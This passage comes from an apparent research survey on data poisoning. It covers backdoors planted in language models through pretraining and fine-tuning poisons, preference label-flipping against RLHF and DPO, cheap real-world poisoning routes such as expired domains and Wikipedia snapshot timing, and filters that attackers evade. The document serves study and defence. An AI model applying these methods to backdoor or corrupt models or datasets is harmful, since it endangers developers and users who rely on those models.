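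A pretraining backdoor must also survive the rest of training. In the Pythia experiments, the attack's success rate declined slowly during further clean pretraining. It fell almost to zero when the researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples in which it answered German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. These tests favoured the defender because the examples trained directly against the behaviour the attacker had taught. A developer who did not know about the backdoor might not include examples like these.

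Other evidence on survival is mixed. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor persisted through fine-tuning, but their harmful-compliance backdoor mostly did not. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown an attack surviving realistic training from beginning to end.

### Choosing a set of poisons

Muhamed and colleagues kept the number of poisons fixed and tested how much the choice of poisons mattered. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three backdoors. One made the model refuse harmless requests, one made it output a destructive computer command, and one made it agree to harmful requests. For each backdoor, every poison had the same trigger and response, so the attacker chose only which requests to attach them to.

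In the main experiments, the attacker picked two to five poisons from a pool of 800 or 900 candidates, and the clean data had 100 or 200 examples. The attacker used trial runs as a profitability oracle. Each trial fine-tuned the model on the clean data and a candidate set, then measured how well the backdoor worked. There were so many possible sets that the attacker could try only a tiny fraction of them and needed a way to choose which ones to try.

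Random selection tries sets at random and keeps the best. Influence-based selection adds up the influence scores of the examples in a set and tries the sets with the highest totals. The researchers tested 14 to 19 kinds of score for each backdoor. The strongest score overall combined TRAK, a method for estimating influence in large networks, with a measure of each candidate's similarity to the test requests.

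The researchers' own method, SAILS, learns to predict the effect of a whole set from its text. The attacker first runs trials on 500 random sets and uses the results to train a small language model, the scorer, to make these predictions. The scorer then ranks 500,000 new sets in about five minutes. The attacker runs trials on about ten of them, mostly from the top of the ranking, adds the results to the scorer's training data, and repeats the process.

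The attacker has to repeat the process because strong sets are rare. If the attacker ranked 500,000 sets, the 500 random trials would have only about a 1% chance of including one that ranked as high as the top ten. Without further trials, the scorer would be rating sets unlike any in its training data.

The attacker can try several of the sets that the scorer ranks highest and use the one that works best, rather than relying on the top-ranked set. Muhamed and colleagues prove that if every prediction is within 5 percentage points of the set's true success rate, the best set tried this way has a success rate at most 10 points below that of the best set in the whole ranking.

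### Results for the same number of trials

The table gives the attack success rate on new requests.

| How the attacker chose the set | Trial runs | Refusal | Command | Harmful compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, average result | 0 | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Influence scores | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| Influence scores | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| At random, keeping the best | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
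| Learned selection | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

Muhamed and colleagues report in their summary that learned selection beats the strongest influence scores by 30 points on average. That comparison uses 1,500 trials for learned selection and only 10 for the influence scores. When both have 1,500, the lead is 21 points. The 77% for learned selection also reflects the strongest version tested for each backdoor. Two search procedures they compared averaged about 72% and 73% when each was used for all three backdoors, still well ahead of the alternatives.

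Influence scores were no better on average than random search when both had 1,500 trials, even though the attacker had a gradient oracle. The scores did help with the refusal backdoor.

Random search can do well when a few sets of poisoned examples are much more effective than the rest. In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues used two poisoned examples to make a shopping agent buy one expensive pair of shoes whenever a user asked for sneakers. Among 750 random pairs of examples, the average success rate was 8.5% and the median was zero, but the best pair reached 84%. Learned selection reached 91%, so testing 750 random pairs and keeping the best one achieved most of the same improvement over an average pair.

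A search with 1,500 trials took about 76 GPU-hours, nearly all of it spent on the trials. A small trial took about three minutes, while a full-scale trial, with longer training and more data, took about 40. The researchers therefore trained the scorer on small trials and ran only ten full-scale ones. The sets they found succeeded 69% of the time on average, compared with 52% for a random search with the same amount of computation.

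Muhamed and colleagues used the smallest number of poisons at which the attack began to work, because the choice of poisons matters most there. An attacker who could add more poisons might get the same result by choosing them at random, but these experiments do not show how many more would be needed.

The experiments also optimised the chosen poison sets only for success and did not test them against active defences. Chosen and random poisons carry the same trigger and response, so there is no obvious reason for one kind to look more suspicious, but the experiments do not settle this.

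### Attacking through an interface

Learned selection requires only the text of the poisons and the results of the trials, so the attacker does not need a gradient oracle. Muhamed and colleagues demonstrated this with Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. They fine-tuned it through a commercial service that did not reveal the weights or gradients. With two poisons and 200 clean examples, random pairs of poisons made the model refuse harmless requests 16% of the time on average. The best of 200 random pairs reached 46%, and learned selection reached 72%.

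The 72% figure is somewhat inflated because, after 200 trials, the researchers tested the ten pairs that the scorer ranked highest and reported the best result on the test requests. Results also varied by about 7 points in either direction across repeated runs. But the lead over random search is large enough that these problems probably do not explain all of it.

The attacker still needs to know a lot about the victim, because a trial is informative only if it resembles the victim's actual training. The main experiments used the victim's own model and clean data. Muhamed and colleagues also tested sets chosen for Llama-3-8B on nine other models. The best of ten chosen sets beat the best of ten random ones in only 16 of 27 comparisons.

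Adding clean data could also defeat the chosen sets. When the researchers doubled the clean data and kept the same poisons, success fell to 0% if each training step averaged over the whole dataset, as in the main experiments. With ordinary small batches, success reached up to 71% in individual runs. This fits the explanation for the fixed counts in pretraining. Doubling the clean data roughly halves each poison's effect on a step that averages over the whole dataset, but leaves its effect on a small batch that contains it about the same.

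### Why the effects do not add up

An additive score can fail because it is inaccurate for individual examples. Muhamed and colleagues tested every candidate on its own and compared the results with the TRAK scores. The rank correlation was 0.52 for the refusal backdoor, 0.23 for the command backdoor and −0.17 for harmful compliance. In the earlier calculation with 10,000 possible corruptions, choosing by score was no better than a random draw when the correlation was zero, and would be worse if it were negative. Consistent with this, the sets with the highest plain TRAK scores never produced harmful compliance, while random sets did so 28% of the time.

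Perfect scores for individual examples would not solve the problem, because examples can amplify or cancel one another's effects. Let R(S) be the success of a set S, and let zᵢ be 1 if example i is in the set and 0 if it is not. Then

R(S) = c + Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

Here c is a constant, and aᵢ is the contribution of example i on its own. bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of using examples i and j together, which is positive for amplification and negative for cancellation. The dots stand for interactions among three or more examples. An additive score keeps only the aᵢ terms.

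Muhamed and colleagues use a construction like the following to prove that ranking examples individually can select a poor set of poisons. Suppose an attacker can use four poisons. Four candidates are worth 1 unit each, and another four are worth 0.9 units each, but every pair among the weaker four adds 0.5 units. Ranking the candidates individually selects the first four, which yield 4 units. The weaker four would have yielded 6.6 units, with 3.6 from their individual values and 3 from their six pairs.

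Poisoned examples interacted strongly in the refusal backdoor. Sets built by choosing one example at a time, with a search like that of Paudice and colleagues, succeeded 0% of the time with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that worked best individually succeeded only 49% of the time when used together, and four copies of the single best example never succeeded.

If the examples' effects were additive, the four with the largest individual effects would form the best possible set. They did not, which suggests that the examples interact. The jump from 0% to 76% alone does not prove this, because additive effects can also produce a threshold.

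A straight line fitted to these results would be misleading, whether interactions, thresholds or both explain them. A developer who tested only sets of two would conclude that the attack did not work. Extending a line through the results for three and four examples would give a success rate of 119% for five. Pretraining also showed a threshold, somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

Searching a larger pool for examples with high additive scores can weaken an attack. In tests on SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters, the researchers expanded the pool from 900 candidates to 50,000. The sets selected by TRAK had higher scores, but their success rate fell from 36% to 16%, probably because a larger pool contains more examples whose scores are far too high. The success rate of learned selection rose from 60% to 68%.

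### Flipping preferences

Developers also train language models on preference data, in which a person or another model has marked the better of two answers to the same request. Some developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. A dishonest annotator can poison either process by marking the worse answer as better, without changing any text.

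Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, calculate how few labels an attacker has to flip to produce a given reward model. They assume at first that the reward model represents each answer by a fixed list of numbers, its features, and learns only how much weight to give each one. Let r be the list of weights and dᵢ the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison i. Let θᵢ be the probability that the label favours the first answer, and let σ be a function that turns any score into a probability. Training then settles on weights for which

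Σ σ(r·dᵢ) dᵢ = Σ θᵢ dᵢ

The labels appear only in the sum on the right, so any two sets of flips that change this sum by the same amount produce the same reward model. Suppose there are two features, and flipping comparison A changes the sum by (1, 0), flipping B by (0, 1), and flipping C by (1, 1). An attacker who planned to flip both A and B can produce the same reward model by flipping only C.

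The equation has one condition for each feature, while the attacker has one possible flip for each comparison, so the attacker can reduce the number of flips most when comparisons greatly outnumber features. Kusaka and colleagues use linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find the solution with the fewest flips, then round it to whole flips.

The experiments tested the method on RLHFPoison, an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model give longer answers. The language models were trained with DPO, which also changes the features, so the theory applied only approximately. The table shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

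| Preference dataset and model | Flips saved | Increase in length, original attack | Increase in length, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 30% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20% | 163% | 127% |

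The method reduced the number of flips more on HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000 comparisons, than on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 74,000, but the attack also became weaker on HH-RLHF. For Phi-3.5-mini, the number of flips fell by 30% and the effect fell by half. For the two Llama models, the effect fell by about a fifth. Some of the reduction in flips may therefore just reflect a weaker attack, and the main comparison does not include RLHFPoison with equally few flips. The reductions of 8% to 13% on PKU-SafeRLHF are more convincing because the attack kept most or all of its effect. On a third dataset, which had fewer comparisons than the models had features, the method did not reduce the number of flips.

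RLHFPoison already chooses which labels to flip, so these figures do not show how many more flips an attacker would need if they were random. Kusaka and colleagues started from random flips only in their experiments with artificial data. They could reproduce the effect of those flips with fewer flips once comparisons outnumbered features by about five to one, and the reduction grew with the dataset. But random flips aren't aimed at a particular goal, so this result does not show how many random flips an attacker would need to achieve one.

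### How each flip moves the model

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study a simplified form of DPO in which the features are fixed. Let oᵢ be +1 if the label favours the first answer and −1 if it favours the second. Let β be a setting that controls how strongly the loss responds to differences between answers, and let uᵢ be the trained model's preference for the first answer relative to that of the model before training. The gradients before and after a flip are

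before: −oᵢβdᵢ · σ(−oᵢβuᵢ)

after: oᵢβdᵢ · σ(oᵢβuᵢ)

The two values of σ sum to 1, so the flip changes the gradient by oᵢβdᵢ, whatever the model's current parameters. In this simplified model, the effects of flips on the gradient add up exactly, unlike the effects of fine-tuning poisons on a backdoor's success.

To make training settle on a particular model, the attacker needs flips whose combined shift cancels g, the gradient of the clean data at that model. Lu and colleagues used the same kind of condition to calculate which models an attacker can reach. Even with exact additivity, finding the smallest such set of flips is hard, because the attacker must find a group of vectors that adds up to a given total. Yang and colleagues note that deciding whether such a group exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. They offer two approximate methods and prove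 that these find the right flips under certain conditions.

They also derive a lower limit. Features have a length of at most 1, so a single flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, and

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / 2β

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If β is 0.1 and ‖g‖ is 200, the attacker needs at least 1,000 flips. The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so a dataset ten times as large with a similar mix of comparisons makes g, and therefore the minimum number of flips, roughly ten times as large. This is the proportional growth that pretraining backdoors avoid. The attacker here is trying to change how the model judges ordinary answers, and all the clean comparisons bear on that. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis with a similar result for attackers who add new comparisons instead of flipping labels.

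The additive formula also gives a rough estimate of how much an attacker could gain by choosing which labels to flip. Suppose there are 100,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, and each flip shifts the gradient by one unit in a random direction. If the attacker flips 1,000 labels at random, the gradient typically moves about half a unit along the desired direction, and is as likely to move backwards as forwards. If the attacker instead flips the 1,000 labels that point most nearly in the desired direction, it moves about 42 units forwards. Real comparisons do not point in random directions, and the attacker must also cancel unwanted movement in other directions, so the true advantage could be very different. But the example shows why random flips are poorly suited to steering a model towards a chosen behaviour.

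To calculate the best flips, the attacker needs the whole labelled dataset and the features of every answer in it. Yang and colleagues' attacker also needs β and the clean gradient at the target model. A real annotator would usually see only the comparisons assigned to them and could flip only those labels. They could still follow a simple rule, such as always preferring the longer answer, without knowing anything about the model.

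## Prices and cases outside the laboratory

Most of the experiments so far start with a fixed number of poisoned examples already in the training data, but a real attacker has to get them there. Researchers have estimated what this would take for several kinds of data, and some of the estimated prices are so low that an attacker would save almost no money by using fewer, better-chosen poisons.

### Expired domains

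Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Anyone who trains on one downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called split-view poisoning. When the owner of a listed website lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. The captions stay the same because they are part of the list.

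Carlini and colleagues priced the expired domains in ten datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images at 0.15 cents each. In the earlier example of 10,000 possible corruptions, choosing the best 100 saved the attacker 800 further corruptions, which would cost about $1.20 at this price.

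The $60 buys the domains that cost least per image, whatever their captions. An attacker with a narrow goal needs images with suitable captions, which cost more. To test such an attack, Carlini and colleagues looked for images whose captions mentioned a chosen kind of object, on domains they could buy for $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 of these images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches images with text. The replaced images made up 0.00025% of the dataset, and the model gave a chosen photograph the attacker's label 60% of the time. An attacker who ignored the captions could have controlled at least 200,000 images for the same $1,000.

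The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To estimate how many people do this, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in training data. However, developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia makes on a published schedule. In frontrunning poisoning, the second attack that Carlini and colleagues describe, the attacker edits an article just before the snapshot program copies it. The false text then stays in that snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live page.

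A snapshot of the English Wikipedia takes nearly a day, and the program copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady rate. An attacker can therefore predict when it will reach a given article:

predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the program reached the article last time − start of the last snapshot)

Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. About 32% of the reversions in the edit history took more than an hour. Allowing for edits made too late or reverted too soon, Carlini and colleagues estimated from these figures that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

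They did not edit Wikipedia themselves, and they expect that its limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users would keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. They give no dollar figure for the attack, which requires accounts and careful timing but no knowledge of the model.

### What the maintainers changed

After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to the most widely used download program that checks each image against its hash and discards any that don't match.

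Checking images against their original hashes stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in the CC3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode their images, which changes the hash. A developer who checked hashes would lose about 1.8 million images that were still available. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

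Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back for a day so that trusted editors could correct it. They estimated that random copying over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of articles, provided the attacker didn't keep restoring the false edits.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia provides only a small share of the text in a modern training collection. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who posts comments on many websites in the hope that some will reach the training data. They estimated the chance of success for a page picked at random from the archive:

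0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first number is the share of pages with comments. The second is the chance that a comment survives when a program extracts the page's text, and the third is the chance that the page then passes the filters of one public data pipeline.

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which was enough for a backdoor in the pretraining experiments. Nearly all of those attempts would fail because the page had no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 comments, based on the same figures.

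Either number could be too low. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them on real websites, and they acknowledge that sites may block automated posting in ways that an archived page does not show. Their comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while each document in the pretraining experiments contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish, so 250 comments may not contain enough text to create the same backdoor.

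Graf and colleagues separately tested whether such text could change a model's preferences. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. When these passages made up 0.001% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean instructions shrank the gap from 11 points to about 2, and the gap after fine-tuning was still less than 3 points when the poisoned share was a hundred times larger. Users of the fine-tuned model would therefore have seen little of the effect.

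### Five dollars of medical misinformation

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, gives an even lower price. In a simulated attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text, replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so the attack had good metric-level stealth.

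In an attack on vaccine information, 2,000 false articles supplied one million of the 100 billion training tokens and increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. The researchers generated the articles for about $5. They estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the number of false articles must grow with the dataset, which is plausible here because false claims about vaccines, unlike a backdoor, compete with accurate articles in the clean data.

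The $5 covers only the writing. The researchers put the articles directly into their copy of the dataset, which an outsider could not do. According to the study's supplementary information, most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed's collections of biomedical papers and abstracts, where publishing false claims is much harder than on an ordinary website. If false articles on the open web passed extraction and filtering at the same low rate as the comments that Graf and colleagues simulated, the attacker would have to publish about 50,000 of them to get 2,000 into the training data. Writing them would cost about $125, so finding places to publish them would probably account for most of the expense.

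### Fake customers

Some attackers, such as a seller who wants an online shop to recommend a product, can compare the cost of an attack directly with the money it brings in. Many recommender systems predict what a customer will like from the ratings of customers with similar tastes. The seller can create fake accounts that give the product top ratings, but each account must also rate other items, or the system will not treat it as similar to any customer.

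In the classic random attack, the fake customers' other ratings are random numbers around the shop's overall average. In the average attack, each of these ratings is close to that item's own average, so the attacker has to know all of those averages.

A simple model shows why this knowledge helps. Suppose items' average ratings vary with a standard deviation of half a star, and each real customer's ratings vary around those averages with a standard deviation of one star. A random profile then has an expected correlation of zero with a real customer. A profile that copies the item averages has a correlation of

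0.5 / √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 0.45

The system will therefore treat the second profile as similar to many customers. A random profile can still match a customer by chance, especially if the two have rated few of the same items. An attacker can create more random profiles to get more of these matches, but more fake accounts leave more evidence of the attack.

Many shops display the average rating beside each item, so an attacker may be able to get the extra knowledge with almost no effort. However, a customer whose ratings always match the averages looks suspicious. If the attacker makes the ratings vary as much as a real customer's, the correlation falls from 0.45 to 0.2. Each better-disguised profile has less influence, so the attacker may need more of them.

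### Testing thefts on a stand-in model

Bank fraud gives an example of a profitability oracle. Banks use models to flag suspicious transfers and regularly retrain them on recent transactions. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated a thief who already controls some customers' accounts and has trained a stand-in for the bank's model.

The thief tests each planned transfer on the stand-in, called the Oracle. If the Oracle rates the transfer as suspicious, the thief lowers the amount and tests it again, or gives up when the amount is too small to be worth stealing. If the bank's real model then accepts the transfer, the bank records it as legitimate. The next retraining can make the model more tolerant of similar transfers, and the thief tries larger amounts.

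Paladini and colleagues added artificial frauds to real transfers from an Italian bank. An attacker who knew everything about the bank's system went unnoticed and took up to €1 million from 30 customers. When the attacker had partial knowledge or none, the bank detected between 55% and 91% of attacks, some of which lasted up to two months before the bank caught them. The average amount stolen ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000, depending on the set-up.

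The thief can also choose how quickly to raise the amounts. A greedy strategy uses a few large transfers, while a conservative one raises the amounts slowly, taking less money at first to attract less attention.

The Oracle is only a partial profitability oracle because it doesn't predict how much a transfer will change the model when the bank retrains it. It predicts only whether the bank will accept the transfer, and so whether the thief will get the money. The euro figures combine money stolen by evading the original model with money stolen after retraining had weakened it. They overstate the thief's profit because they leave out the cost of malware, stolen data and moving the money. Paladini and colleagues also acknowledge that a thief would struggle to obtain the real bank transfers needed to train the stand-in.

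### Poison Fountain

Some campaigns try to damage AI models in general and openly ask the public to help. One is Poison Fountain, which generates text and code with deliberate errors that website owners can serve to AI companies' crawlers. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported on 12 January that the project had launched the week before, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates its release to December 2025.

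The project's organisers say on its website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Landymore notes that it is unclear how many websites will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter out the material.

Zhang and colleagues tested parts of this plan. They collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and had three people check a sample of 322. About 68% of the sample contained at least one defect, such as broken logic or an invented fact. They also ran the code through the public filters used to prepare StarCoder2's training data, which accepted 93.6% of it, close to the 95.0% acceptance rate for ordinary public code.

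Much less of the material had reached Common Crawl, an archive that developers use. It contained 14 documents from the service's own feed, collected between January and June 2026. Zhang and colleagues also found one independent website serving the material, but Common Crawl had no record of that site. Commercial AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers collect, so they could have collected more.

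These measurements cover the poison's quality and how it might reach training data, but not its effect on a trained model. About 40% of the 306 discussion threads in the project's Reddit community contained claims that the service works, and about 16% contained doubts. The errors have no common trigger, so the backdoor results give little reason to expect noticeable damage from a few hundred documents.

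Nightshade, a tool that artists use to protect their images, is a form of targeted poisoning because it makes calculated changes to an image before the artist publishes it. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 such images corrupted an image generator's response to a chosen prompt, and later work showing that this kind of protection weakens when model developers adapt their training. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. Artists didn't need to understand the method or the model because Nightshade's developers had already worked out how to craft the poisons.

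### False stories that chatbots repeat

Other groups publish large numbers of false articles that chatbots may pick up. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims from the network, the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time.

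This doesn't show that the articles poisoned the models' training data, because many chatbots search the web while answering a question and can repeat an article they never trained on. Several of those that NewsGuard tested cited the network's articles as sources.

In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page in which he falsely ranked himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Developers could hardly have trained and released new models in that time, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through web search, although the post's title refers to training data.

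The same explanation fits a story in AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), which reports that online groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search company can correct such an answer by removing the source page from its results, but that is not enough if a model has learned the false claim in training.

### The attacks that nobody records

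Successful stealthy attacks rarely appear in public records, so the known cases probably make poisoning look cruder than it is. For example, if 2% of 100 careful attacks and 80% of 20 crude ones came to light, the record would contain 2 careful attacks and 16 crude ones, even though careful attacks were five times as common. Campaigns such as Poison Fountain are especially likely to appear because they need publicity to recruit website owners.

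Carlini and colleagues looked for past split-view attacks by searching for domains that had changed both their owner and their images. In CC3M they found one, owned by a company that showed advertisements in place of the images. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M either, but they examined only a few thousand of the more than 4 million domains that had at least one changed image. If an attacker had bought a dozen of the 4 million, a random sample of 3,000 would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. The search also compared images by general similarity, so it could have missed poisoned images that looked almost the same as the originals.

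Attackers rarely publish their costs, so nearly all prices come from researchers. These prices cover items that are easy to price, such as domain names or generated text, and leave out labour, failed attempts and the risk of prosecution. A criminal who already controls thousands of hijacked accounts might pay less than a newcomer to place the same poisoned data.

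## Tests of filters and robust training against both attacks

A poisoned example does harm only if it stays in the training data and changes the model. Developers can therefore filter out suspicious examples, limit how much any one example affects the model, or repair the model after training. Researchers have often tested these defences against only one kind of attack, but a defence that stops targeted poisoning may do little against random poisoning, and vice versa.

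### Filters that look for outliers

An outlier filter scores each training example by how unusual it looks and discards those with the highest scores. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to pass five common filters:

| Filter | Discards examples that | How the poisons pass |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | lie far from the average of their class | They stay just inside the permitted distance. |
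| Slab | lie far from that average along the line joining the two class averages | They stay just inside the permitted distance. |
| Loss | fit badly with a model trained on all the data | They cluster, so that training fits them. |
| SVD | lie outside the few directions that account for most of the data's variation | They cluster, so that those directions include them. |
| Nearest neighbours | lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | They cluster, so that each has close neighbours. |

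Attackers can cluster their poisoned points with little loss of effect. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang studied linear classifiers with two classes, including logistic regression and support vector machines. They proved that copies of two distinct points, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could. The proof assumes that the filter accepts a fixed convex region.

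The L2 and slab filters are harder to evade by clustering poisons, because a small share of poisons barely moves a class average. But that also lets an attacker predict which region the filters will accept and search it for damaging poisons.

The loss filter depends on the trained model, which depends on the poisons. To avoid this circularity, the attacker can first build a decoy, a model that does badly on the test data. The attacker then looks for poisons that the decoy fits well and that would make training settle near it. If training ends up close to the decoy, the poisons have a low loss and the filter keeps them.

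The attacker could add poisons equal to 3% of the clean data, and each filter then removed 5% of each class. On the Enron spam dataset, about 124 poisons raised the test error from 3% to 24%. On the IMDB film review dataset, 750 poisons raised it from 12% to 29%. These figures are for whichever filter worked best against the attack.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of computing the poisons for Enron:

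| Attack | Error if the attacker knows the test emails | Error if not | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence: follow the gradient of the test loss | 18.3% | 10.9% | 286 minutes |
| KKT: solve for poisons that lead to the decoy | 22.6% | 16.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max: keep adding points that the current model fits badly but the decoy fits well | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes |

Evading the filters therefore required little computation, but it relied on the attacker seeing all the clean training data and knowing how the developer would train. When the developer used a different loss function from the one the attacker had assumed, the loss filter prevented much of the damage, although the other four filters still failed. The attacks were also weaker on two image datasets.

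Koh and colleagues added test emails with flipped labels to the training set, which did much less damage than crafted poisons. They did not test random label flips, but they point out that outlier filters are suited to anomalies that arise independently, because such examples rarely form clusters.

A random poisoner could still get past a filter that removes a fixed share of the data by corrupting more examples than the filter can remove. In the earlier example of 10,000 possible corruptions, 100 chosen ones did as much damage as 900 random ones. A perfect filter that removed 5% of the data would eliminate all 100 chosen corruptions but at most 500 of the random ones. The remaining 400 would make up 4.2% of the filtered data. Real filters would miss more, especially since random flips were the hardest poisons to detect in the 2018 comparison of label flips and optimised poisons.

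### Hiding inside ordinary noise

Regression models predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, so an attacker can make each poison only slightly wrong. In their January 2026 study, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, model an attacker who wants both damage and stealth. The attacker chooses poisons that maximise

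α · (error of the poisoned model) − (1 − α) · R

where R is the risk of detection and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The researchers rescale both terms so that neither dominates.

The calculation of R uses two lines parallel to the regression line for the clean data, one above it and one below, each one standard deviation of the clean data's errors away. R is the poisons' loss against the upper line multiplied by their loss against the lower one, so it is small when the poisons lie close to either line. Each poison then has about the same error as a typical clean data point, but together the poisons can still tilt the regression line.

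Poisons that are stealthy at the data level do less damage than obvious ones, so an attacker who uses them needs more. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider a larger number of poisons realistic when the data come from many identical sensors, because someone who can compromise one can compromise others with little extra effort. Choosing examples for their effect usually reduces the number of poisons needed.

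The tests of the attack used four datasets, with poisons making up as much as 45% of the training data. The defences included TRIM, which repeatedly trains a model and keeps the examples with the smallest errors, and SEVER, which removes examples with unusual gradients. When the attacker gave stealth most of the weight (α = 0.1), most defences produced a less accurate model than training on all the data, including the poisons.

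A filter can raise the proportion of poison in the data if it removes clean outliers and leaves the poisons. Suppose 20% of the data are poisoned and a filter discards 40% of the examples, all of them clean. Poisons then make up a third of what remains. The researchers set the filters with a fixed quota, including TRIM and SEVER, to reject 40% of the data because they were testing large attacks. With 5% poison, these filters would discard clean examples making up at least 35% of the data, so some of the harm may come from this setting.

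Their own defence, BayesClean, does not need a quota. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a variance as well as a value:

variance = estimated noise in the data + uncertainty about the model's weights

BayesClean then rejects points that lie too many standard deviations from the prediction. Poisons that do not fit the clean pattern raise the noise estimate, which widens the accepted band. This helps keep clean points inside the band even when the poisons pull the regression line away from them.

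BayesClean did about as well as other defences against small attacks and better than most when poisons exceeded roughly 20–30% of the data, including against stealthy attacks. But it may discard a lot of clean data. Its threshold in the experiments was half a standard deviation. If errors are normally distributed, only about 38% of clean points would fall within that distance of the prediction. The published rule compares absolute values, though, so the actual share depends on the data.

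The attacker in these tests did not know which defence the developer used. An attacker who knew about BayesClean could place poisons closer to the regression line, but would probably need still more of them.

The study did not include random poisons. Random errors in the recorded values would partly cancel out, so they should tilt the line less. But they would also widen BayesClean's band, so the filter would miss more of the poisons. If 20% of the points had errors five times the usual size, the noise variance would rise from 1 to 5.8 and the band would be about 2.4 times as wide.

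### Limiting each example's pull

Gradient clipping keeps every example but limits how far each one can move the model. If an example's gradient g is longer than a set limit C, the training program shortens it:

g′ = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Hong and colleagues tested a training method developed for privacy, which clips gradients in this way and then adds random noise to them.

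Clipping each example's gradient to norm at most C can affect both attackers because every poison acts through its gradient. In a batch of m examples, k poisons can move the parameters by at most ηkC/m in one step, regardless of their content, where η is the step size.

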